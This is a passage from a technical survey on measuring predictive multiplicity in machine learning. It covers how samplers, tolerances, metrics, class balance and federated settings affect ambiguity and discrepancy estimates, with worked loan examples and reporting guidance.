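A larger sample reduces this noise but doesn't change the distribution the sampler draws from. This is why the retrained trees could overstate δ-ambiguity on some datasets and understate it on another, as reported earlier. A conflict ratio from retraining is best read as an estimate for that training procedure, and may not approach the ratio over the full Rashomon set.

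Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a positive conflict ratio is enough to identify a conflict, but a ratio of zero may mean either that the models all agree or that the sample is not varied enough. If 500 independent models all agree about a person, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the sampler's models would predict differently. This bound doesn't cover models that the sampler can't produce.

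### A thousand models, 54 lists of patients

The number of models in a sample can greatly overstate how much variety it contains. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, compared four samplers on the problem of allocating a limited number of places in a hospital's care programme. They used a partly synthetic version of real patient records and simulated groups of 1,000 patients. Patients qualified if they had at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. Each model scored the patients, and the highest-scoring patients got the places.

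The table shows the results when 32% of patients qualified and there were places for 25%. All the models counted had a validation loss within 0.01 of the best model from the same sampler.

| Sampler | Competing models | Different lists of selected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of features | 1,674 | 502 |
| Bootstrap samples of the training data | 997 | 997 |
| Different order of the training data | 959 | 75 |
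| Weight perturbation | 999 | 54 |

Every model from the bootstrap samples selected a different group of patients, but the 999 models made by weight perturbation produced only 54 different groups. The formula (1 − q)^m assumes independent draws, so entering m = 999 for the perturbed models would greatly overstate how thorough the sample was. The models from different data orders were not independent either, because Jain and colleagues took them from successive stages of training the same network.

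Weight perturbation performed poorly here, although it gave the highest estimates in the dropout study. This is probably because Jain and colleagues used it to raise the scores of patients in the validation data, then counted selections among other patients. Perturbation works for the people it targets, but the resulting models may hardly differ in their predictions for anyone else.

Depending on the sampler, 15% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any sampled model. Adding models can lower this figure but never raise it, the opposite of a worst-case measure, so the share of qualified patients whom every competing model would exclude may be smaller than the samples suggest.

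Jain and colleagues also compared the samples with all the possible selections that would fill the places with the same number of qualified patients. There are usually a huge number of these. For example, there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who qualify. Two selections drawn at random from all the possible ones agreed on a patient about 75% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for two selections from the sampled models.

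Sampling alone cannot explain a difference this large. Many of the possible selections treat patients with identical records differently, which a model that uses only the records cannot do. Jain and colleagues give two further causes that would remain even with the complete Rashomon set. Always choosing the highest scores rules out many selections, and the available features may lead every good model to give some qualified patients low scores. Their study is strong evidence that samplers differ in the variety of models they find, but it doesn't measure how much of the Rashomon set each sampler missed.

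### Reading a flat curve

A common check is to plot the estimate against the number of sampled models and stop sampling when the curve levels off. For a worst-case measure, a flat curve means only that recent models have added little, and the estimate may still be well below the true value.

Suppose 1,000 people have yes-or-no decisions. For 400 of them, 20% of the sampler's models reverse the baseline's decision, and for another 200, only 0.1% do. A further 100 people have decisions that only models beyond the sampler's reach would reverse. No competing model reverses the decisions about the remaining 300, so true ambiguity is 70%. On average, the sample would give these estimates:

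| Models | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 60% |

A developer who stopped at 100 models would see an almost flat curve at 42%. Continuing to 10,000 models would raise the estimate to 60%, and further sampling would not change it.

A more sensitive check is to count the people whose decisions exactly one sampled model reverses. That count divided by the number of models estimates how many more people the next model will make ambiguous. In the example, there would be about 18 such people at 100 models, so one more person would become ambiguous for every five or six further models. That is a clear sign that the sample is incomplete, even though the curve looks flat. But this check also assumes independent draws, and it can't detect the 100 people who are out of reach.

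Experiments have produced misleadingly flat curves of this kind. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that their estimates on the US employment data settled early as they added trees, but the estimates settled at a lower ambiguity when all the trees used the same training data than when they were trained on bootstrap samples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports a levelling-off as ε grows, which should be read with the same caution because raising ε only admits more of the models that a sampler has already produced.

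For an average-case measure, a flat curve shows that the estimate has stabilized for one sampler's distribution. Another sampler's curve could flatten at a higher or lower level.

Comparing samplers can reveal a problem that isn't visible in a single curve. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared pairs of sampled sets by taking the difference between each person's two conflict ratios and averaging it over everyone in the test data. Bootstrapping, adding noise to the features, and drawing new data gave similar ratios for the same people, while reusing the same training data gave noticeably different ones. For worst-case measures, a developer can also pool the competing models from several samplers. If the samplers use the same baseline, tolerance and hypothesis class, the pooled estimate is at least as high as the highest separate estimate and still can't exceed the true value.

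## Comparing measures across datasets

An ambiguity of 40% on one dataset and 20% on another doesn't show that predictive multiplicity is worse on the first. Both figures depend on how the researchers defined and found the competing models, and another measure may rank the datasets the other way round. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found such a reversal with logistic regression, using log loss as the metric, ε = 1% and δ = 20%:

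| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammo | breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| apnea | sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| compas_arrest | re-arrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnea data have the highest ambiguity and the lowest discrepancy. Dividing ambiguity by discrepancy gives the minimum number of alternative models needed to produce both figures, about 80 for apnea and 10 for each of the other two datasets. Apnea should most concern a hospital that wants to know how many patients' risk estimates depend on the choice of model, but it is the least worrying of the three if the hospital only wants to know how much one replacement model could change.

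These three results use the same metric, tolerance and type of model. Published figures from separate studies usually differ in at least one of these, and any difference in set-up can change the result.

### Baseline error and the ceiling on discrepancy

For yes-or-no decisions, discrepancy can't exceed 2R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the baseline's error rate and ε is the tolerance. This ceiling is higher for less accurate baselines, so dividing discrepancy by it adjusts for differences in accuracy. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, Marx and colleagues' baseline had an error rate of 32.7%, so the ceiling at a tolerance of one percentage point is 66.4%. The measured discrepancy of 17% is about a quarter of that.

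Suppose a lender's baseline model is wrong about 5% of applicants, and discrepancy at the same tolerance is 8%. This is less than half the COMPAS figure, but it is 73% of the maximum possible discrepancy, which is 11%. The competing model that differs most from the lender's baseline makes at most 30% of the baseline's mistakes, compared with about three quarters for COMPAS.

The normalised figure describes how differently the models make their mistakes. It doesn't replace the original figure, because applicants are affected by the original 8%, not the normalised 73%. It also can't be calculated for ambiguity, which has no comparable upper bound, or for discrepancy between scores, so it can't be used on the three datasets in the table.

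### What a tolerance of 1% means

A tolerance of "1%" can mean one percentage point of error, 0.01 of log loss, or 1% of the baseline's loss. If the baseline's error rate is 30%, a tolerance of 1% of that rate allows an increase of only 0.3 percentage points.

Even in the same units, a tolerance can be strict on one dataset and loose on another. Marx and colleagues' eight test sets ranged from 1,076 people to about 22,900. With an error rate of 33%, the standard error is 1.4 points for the smallest test set and 0.3 for the largest. One point is therefore 0.7 standard errors in one case and 3.2 in the other. A model that does one point worse on the small test set may really be as good as the baseline, but on the large one it is almost certainly worse. (These standard errors are for a single model. The difference between two models that rarely disagree is less noisy.)

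Hsu and Calmon suggest basing ε on this uncertainty. A developer recalculates the baseline's loss on many bootstrap samples of the test set to get a confidence interval, then sets ε to the distance from the baseline's loss to the upper end of the interval. ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so quadrupling n roughly halves it. In support, they cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that there is no moral harm in using a model that is provably more accurate than the alternatives.

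Multiplicity measured with a fixed ε shows how much predictions could change if a developer gave up a stated amount of accuracy, whereas multiplicity measured with a bootstrap ε shows how much choice among models the test data leave open. With a bootstrap ε, a larger dataset therefore tends to have lower multiplicity simply because it is larger.

One remedy is to compare datasets at the same size. *High AUROC, high instability*, by Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, does this for models that predict colorectal cancer, lung cancer and dementia from two health databases. They drew training samples with between 350 and 5,000 cases of the disease and retrained on 200 bootstrap samples at each size. Using every available predictor improved AUC but made predictions for individuals less stable. Comparisons between datasets therefore have to use the same set of features as well as the same sample size.

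The tolerance can also distort a developer's comparison of two versions of the same dataset. *Data as a Lever* defines the Rashomon set by the same absolute limit on the loss for both versions. Suppose the limit is 10 errors on 100 training cases, and the developer replaces a case that every good model gets right with one that they all get wrong. Models with exactly 10 errors now have 11 and leave the set, and no others join, so ambiguity cannot rise. If the limit were instead a margin above the baseline's errors, it would rise by one along with them, and the set would not change.

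The paper proves this result for datasets that differ in one case, under conditions like those in the example, and conjectures a similar one for larger differences. The result reverses the usual finding that harder tasks have more multiplicity, which comes from studies that set a separate limit for each task. An absolute limit makes sense for two versions of one task, because cleaning the data shouldn't change what counts as a good model, but it makes little sense for unrelated tasks, where the same loss may be excellent on one and poor on the other. Data preparation can matter a good deal in practice. On one income dataset, the method of filling in missing values moved multiplicity from 14% to 24%.

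Any single tolerance ε is open to dispute, so a curve over several values is more informative. Hsu and Calmon used tolerances of .01, .02, .05 and .10, and found that capacity rose by different amounts between .01 and .02 on the census income and COMPAS data. If two datasets' curves cross, which dataset has the higher value depends on the tolerance.

A curve also shows where a measure stops being informative. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) computed ambiguity and discrepancy on four datasets used to predict when machines will fail. At a tolerance of ε = .01, both measures reached 100% on one dataset for some values of δ. At looser tolerances, they reached or approached 100% on most of the datasets, so they could no longer be used to distinguish those datasets.

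### Error rate, loss, AUC and calibration

The same numerical tolerance admits different models under different metrics. In the example of six loan applicants, let ε = .045 with g0 as the baseline. All four models have the same error rate, so they all qualify under that metric. Under log loss, g1 and g2 do not qualify because their losses exceed that of g0 by more than ε. AUC also excludes them. Of the nine pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, g0 and g3 rank eight correctly, while g1 and g2 rank at most seven correctly, counting a tie as half.

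Calibration gives another set of models. A model is well calibrated if, among people with similar scores, the average score matches the share for whom the outcome happens. Expected calibration error sorts people into groups by score and averages the gap between these two numbers, weighting each group by its size. With only six applicants, the simplest choice is a single group. Half of them default, and the average scores are .50 for g0, .54 for g1, .43 for g2 and .45 for g3. Before rounding, g1's gap is .042 and g3's is .047, so only g0 and g1 belong to the set.

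| Metric | Competing models at ε = .045 | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | g0, g1, g2, g3 | 4/6 |
| Log loss | g0, g3 | 0 |
| AUC | g0, g3 | 0 |
| Calibration error, one group | g0, g1 | 2/6 |

The metric used to select models can change which dataset appears to have the most multiplicity. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the widest viable prediction ranges on the apnea dataset when they selected models by log loss, and on the mammo dataset when they selected them by AUC. They recommend using the metric that matters in the application, because a small change in log loss can accompany a large change in AUC.

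### Class balance and scores near the threshold

When an outcome is rare, a low discrepancy is partly a result of that rarity. If 5% of people default, a model that always predicts repayment has a 5% error rate. A baseline at least as good as that model has an error rate of at most 5%, so discrepancy can't exceed 10% plus ε. With equal classes, the same reasoning allows a discrepancy of up to 100%.

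Class balance alone can also change ambiguity. Suppose 90% of defaulters and 5% of repayers have ambiguous decisions. Overall ambiguity is then about 9% if 5% of applicants default, and 48% if half of them do. In two datasets with few positive cases, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that multiplicity often fell on those cases. In the mammo and compas_arrest data, which are roughly balanced, ambiguity was about the same in both classes. Reporting ambiguity separately for each class avoids the problem.

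Researchers often use a different performance metric when one class is rare, which makes comparison harder still. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (2025) uses the F1-score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants default. One model catches 30 of them with 20 false alarms, and another catches 25 with 15 false alarms. Both make 40 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but their F1-scores are .60 and .56. At a tolerance of .01, they count as competing models under accuracy but not under F1.

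Two datasets can also differ in how many people have scores close to the threshold. Among networks with losses within .05 of the best, Hsu and Calmon found an ambiguity of 38% on COMPAS and 50% on their high-school student data. They attribute the high values to the networks giving most people similar scores for both classes, which is plausible because average accuracy was only 65% on COMPAS and 62% on the school data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found high ambiguity near a risk of 50% on all seven of their datasets. In the mammo data, with ε = .5% on AUC and δ = 20%, everyone with a baseline score between 45% and 55% was ambiguous.

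Comparing people with similar baseline scores helps explain why overall ambiguity differs between datasets. If two datasets have the same ambiguity near the threshold and the same ambiguity far from it, any overall difference comes from the share of people near the threshold.

Rare outcomes also affect measures that use δ. If someone's baseline score is .02, no competing model can lower it by 20 percentage points, so the change counts at δ = .20 only if a model raises the score to at least .22, 11 times the original estimate. Vereijken and colleagues report the width of each risk group's predictions both as probabilities and as log-odds. The ranges .01 to .04 and .40 to .43 are both three percentage points wide, but in log-odds the first is about 11 times as wide as the second.

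### More than two classes

Rashomon capacity, 2^C, ranges from 1 to the number of classes, c, so it seems natural to rescale it before comparing a two-class task with a ten-class one. Two options are C / log₂ c and (2^C − 1) / (c − 1). Both range from 0 to 1, but they can give quite different values between those endpoints.

Suppose some competing models assign probability 1 to a handwritten digit being a 3, and others assign probability 1 to its being an 8. Capacity is 2 whether the task has two classes or ten. Both rescaled values are 1 with two classes but fall to .30 and .11 with ten, although the models disagree just as completely. Rescaling is useful for measuring how close a case comes to the greatest possible conflict. The original capacity, reported with the number of classes, is better for measuring how many classes are seriously in dispute.

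Ambiguity doesn't need rescaling, but finer classes give models more ways to disagree. If one lender's models predict "on time", "late" or "default" and another's predict only "repay" or "default", the first lender should merge "on time" and "late" into "repay" before counting conflicts. This removes conflicts between "on time" and "late", which the second lender's models could not have had.

### Averages and tails

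Two datasets can have the same mean even if multiplicity is mild and widespread in one and severe and rare in the other. Suppose that in one dataset of 100 people, five have a pairwise disagreement of .50 and the rest have none, while in another everyone has .025. Both means are .025, but the mean among the 5% of people with the highest disagreement is .50 in the first dataset and .025 in the second.

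Hsu and Calmon therefore report the mean capacity of the top 1% and the top 5% of cases. Even these two summaries can give different impressions. With 100 decision trees per dataset, the top 5% averaged 1.37 (±.16) on census income and 1.22 on the school data, a difference that may be noise given the first figure's margin. The top 1% averaged 1.72 and 1.25 (each ±.02), a clear difference. The type of model mattered even more, because random forests averaged 1.00 or 1.01 on both datasets.

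The top 1% of a test set of 1,000 is only ten people, so an estimate based on them can be unstable. Researchers should also state whether they report the mean of the top 1% or the 99th percentile, the value at which that group begins. The mean is always at least as high as the percentile.

### Training data, test data and samples

Studies also differ in whether they use training or test data to select models and to measure multiplicity. *Data as a Lever* selects models on training data and measures multiplicity on test data, which matches the order in which a developer chooses a model during training and the choice later affects people.

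The difference between discrepancy on training data and on test data may be small for simple models, as with the COMPAS classifier that changed 17% of decisions in the training data and 15% in the test data. It can be much larger for flexible models. If a network's training error is 0.1% and ε is one percentage point, discrepancy on the training data can't exceed 1.2%, however much the competing networks disagree about new people. A comparison between a linear model and a large network should therefore use test data.

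Using the same number of sampled models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the earlier ridge regression calculation, 100 models drawn uniformly covered 67% of a person's true range with ten weights, but only 25% with 100 weights. If the true range were .40 wide in both cases, the estimates would be about .27 and .10. The dataset with more features would seem to have less multiplicity because the sample covered less of its Rashomon set. Using the same number of training runs is no better, since far more runs may qualify on one dataset than on another.

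A better rule is to stop sampling on each dataset when further models add less than a chosen amount to the measure. It is also better to use more than one sampler, because a sampler that works well on one dataset may work less well on another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that the difference between shuffling the training cases and using dropout was less consistent on one tabular dataset, Waveform, than on the others.

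Comparisons between datasets also depend on the hypothesis class. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* measured discrepancy, the largest disagreement between a model with default settings and models with tuned settings, on 21 datasets. Discrepancy was relatively low for decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a person from similar people in the data. It varied widely across datasets for support vector machines and elastic nets (linear models with two penalties on the weights). A difference between two datasets under one type of model may therefore be much smaller under another. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise advise interpreting conflict ratios relative to the chosen class.

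### Data held at several sites

A measure can have several values on a single dataset, depending on how the Rashomon set is defined. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals, called clients, each train a model on their own data, and a server combines the results into a shared model without the clients sharing their records. Heilmann and colleagues define three kinds of Rashomon set for this setting. A global set uses the clients' average performance difference, weighted by how much data each client has. A t-agreement set requires the difference to be within ε for at least a share t of the clients. An individual set uses only one client's data.

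They illustrate this with three models and three clients. Client 1 has 1,000 records, and clients 2 and 3 have 500 each. The accuracy of h1 differs from that of h2 by .001, .001 and .003 at the three clients, and the accuracy of h3 differs from that of h2 by .006, .002 and .004. With h2 as the baseline and ε = .002, the competing models are:

| Rule | Competing models |
|---|---|
| Global, weighted average | h1, h2 |
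| At least two thirds of clients | h1, h2 |
| At least one third of clients | h1, h2, h3 |
| Client 1 alone | h1, h2 |
| Client 2 alone | h1, h2, h3 |
| Client 3 alone | h2 |

Client 3 has no multiplicity by any measure, because it has only one acceptable model, while client 2 could choose between three.

Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 candidate models for each set-up, mostly with 20 simulated clients. The global sets generally had higher multiplicity than the t-agreement sets. On census income data, no model met even the loosest tolerance, four percentage points of accuracy, at 90% of the clients. Multiplicity at individual clients often fell outside the range of the global and t-agreement results, so an average over the federation can be a poor guide for any one client.

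Not all the federated measures are comparable with the ordinary ones. If every client uses the same Rashomon set, the average of the clients' ambiguities, weighted by size, equals the ambiguity for the combined data. Federated discrepancy, though, is calculated by multiplying each client's discrepancy by its share of the data and taking the largest result. Suppose a model reverses 10% of decisions at each of three clients, the largest of which has half the data. The model reverses 10% of decisions overall, but the formula gives 5%. With 20 equally large clients, the formula could never give more than 5%.

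Heilmann and colleagues found much higher discrepancy on one central test set than under the federated definitions, and suggest that the federated definitions make predictions less volatile. If they used the formula as printed, at least part of the difference comes from the formula's arithmetic. The server could instead collect from each client the number of decisions each model reverses, add up the counts for each model, and take the largest total. This would give the ordinary discrepancy without any client sharing individual records.

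### How far the measures agree

No published study seems to have correlated the main measures with one another across many datasets. Across the three datasets at the start of this section, ambiguity and discrepancy have a rank correlation of −.5, but three points are far too few to establish a pattern.

Some studies compare measures within a dataset. Banerjee and colleagues report that their consistency score agrees more closely with established multiplicity measures than earlier consistency measures do. This agreement is about which individual cases have conflicting predictions, and two measures can agree on that but still rank datasets differently.

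*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) studies models that forecast a series of future values. It considers seven ways two forecasts can differ, including in size, direction, shape and timing. On the ATM 1D dataset, discrepancy varied much more across the seven than ambiguity did. Discrepancy ranged from 16% to 76%, while ambiguity was 100% for six of them and 90% for the other.

The paper also compared each kind of difference with the average gap between two forecasts at each point in time. The rank correlation with this average gap was close to 1 for differences in magnitude, lower for step-by-step changes and volatility, and weak or absent for direction, shape and timing. A small average gap therefore doesn't show that two models forecast a peak at the same time.

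A high correlation between two measures can follow from their definitions. With two classes, Rashomon capacity is a function of the two ends of the viable prediction range, so capacity usually rises with the range's width. Pairwise disagreement and the conflict ratio always rank people in the same order, because both depend only on how the models' votes split. Correlations between measures computed from different quantities, such as ambiguity and score variance, would be more informative.

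### Two loan portfolios compared

Suppose a lender wants to know whether the choice of model matters more for personal loans or for mortgages. One team reports an ambiguity of 40% for personal loans, measured on training data with a tolerance of two points. Another reports 18% for mortgages, measured on test data with a tolerance of one point. The lender can't compare these figures directly, because the teams used different tolerances and different kinds of data.

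The lender first repeats both analyses on test data, using logistic regression with the same number of features, the error rate as the metric and a threshold of .50. The personal-loan test set has 1,000 people and a baseline error rate of 30%. The mortgage test set has 25,000 people and a baseline error rate of 10%. With 200 competing models from bootstrap retraining and a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity is 32% for personal loans and 18% for mortgages.

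Next, the lender checks whether the samples are large enough by counting the people for whom exactly one model reverses the decision. There are five for personal loans and 1,250 for mortgages, so the next model will probably add about 0.025 ambiguous people to the personal loan count, out of 1,000, and about 6 to the mortgage count, out of 25,000. As a share of the test set, the mortgage estimate is still rising ten times as fast as the personal loan estimate. After 1,000 models, ambiguity is 33% for personal loans and 24% for mortgages, and both estimates have nearly stopped rising.

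The lender then computes both measures at several tolerances:

| ε in points | Personal loans, ambiguity | Personal loans, discrepancy | Mortgages, ambiguity | Mortgages, discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 9% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 12% | 24% | 11% |
| 1.4 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 13% |

Personal loans have higher ambiguity than mortgages at every tolerance, so a larger share of personal loan applicants have a decision that depends on the model. At a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy is almost the same, at 12% for personal loans and 11% for mortgages. But the maximum possible discrepancy is 61% for personal loans and 21% for mortgages, so discrepancy is 20% of its maximum for personal loans and 52% for mortgages. The mortgage models make fewer mistakes, and the one that differs most from the baseline shares fewer of its mistakes with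 it.

If the tolerance is instead set to one standard error, ambiguity is 38% for personal loans (a tolerance of about 1.4 points) and 9% for mortgages (about 0.2 points). With 25,000 test cases, the lender can show that many of the alternative mortgage models are worse than the baseline.

About half of the gap between 38% ambiguity for personal loans and 9% for mortgages comes from the larger mortgage test set. If the lender had only 1,000 mortgages to test on, the standard error would be about one point and ambiguity roughly 24%, so the gap would be 14 points instead of 29. The choice of model would still affect a larger share of decisions in personal loans.

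### What a report should state

Hsu and Calmon recommend disclosing predictive multiplicity in model cards, the short documents that developers publish to describe a model. For others to be able to compare the results with their own, a report should state:

- the version of the dataset, how the developer filled in missing values, the number of people in the training and test data, and the share in each class;
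- the hypothesis class, the features, and the baseline with its performance;
- the performance metric, and whether the developer selected models and measured multiplicity on training or test data;
- the value and units of ε, whether it is a margin, a proportion or an absolute limit, the reason for choosing it, and results at several other values;
- the decision threshold, δ if the measure uses one, and the share of people with baseline scores near the threshold;
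- the formula and scale of each measure, and the number of classes;
- for discrepancy between decisions, the ceiling 2R(h₀) + ε as well as the original figure;
- for measures of individuals, the mean and at least one summary of the highest values;
- what the sampler varied, how many candidates it produced, how many qualified, and how the estimates changed as models were added;
- whether each figure is exact, a lower bound, or an estimate for one distribution of models;
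- for data held at several sites, whose data determined which models qualified, and how the sites' results were combined.
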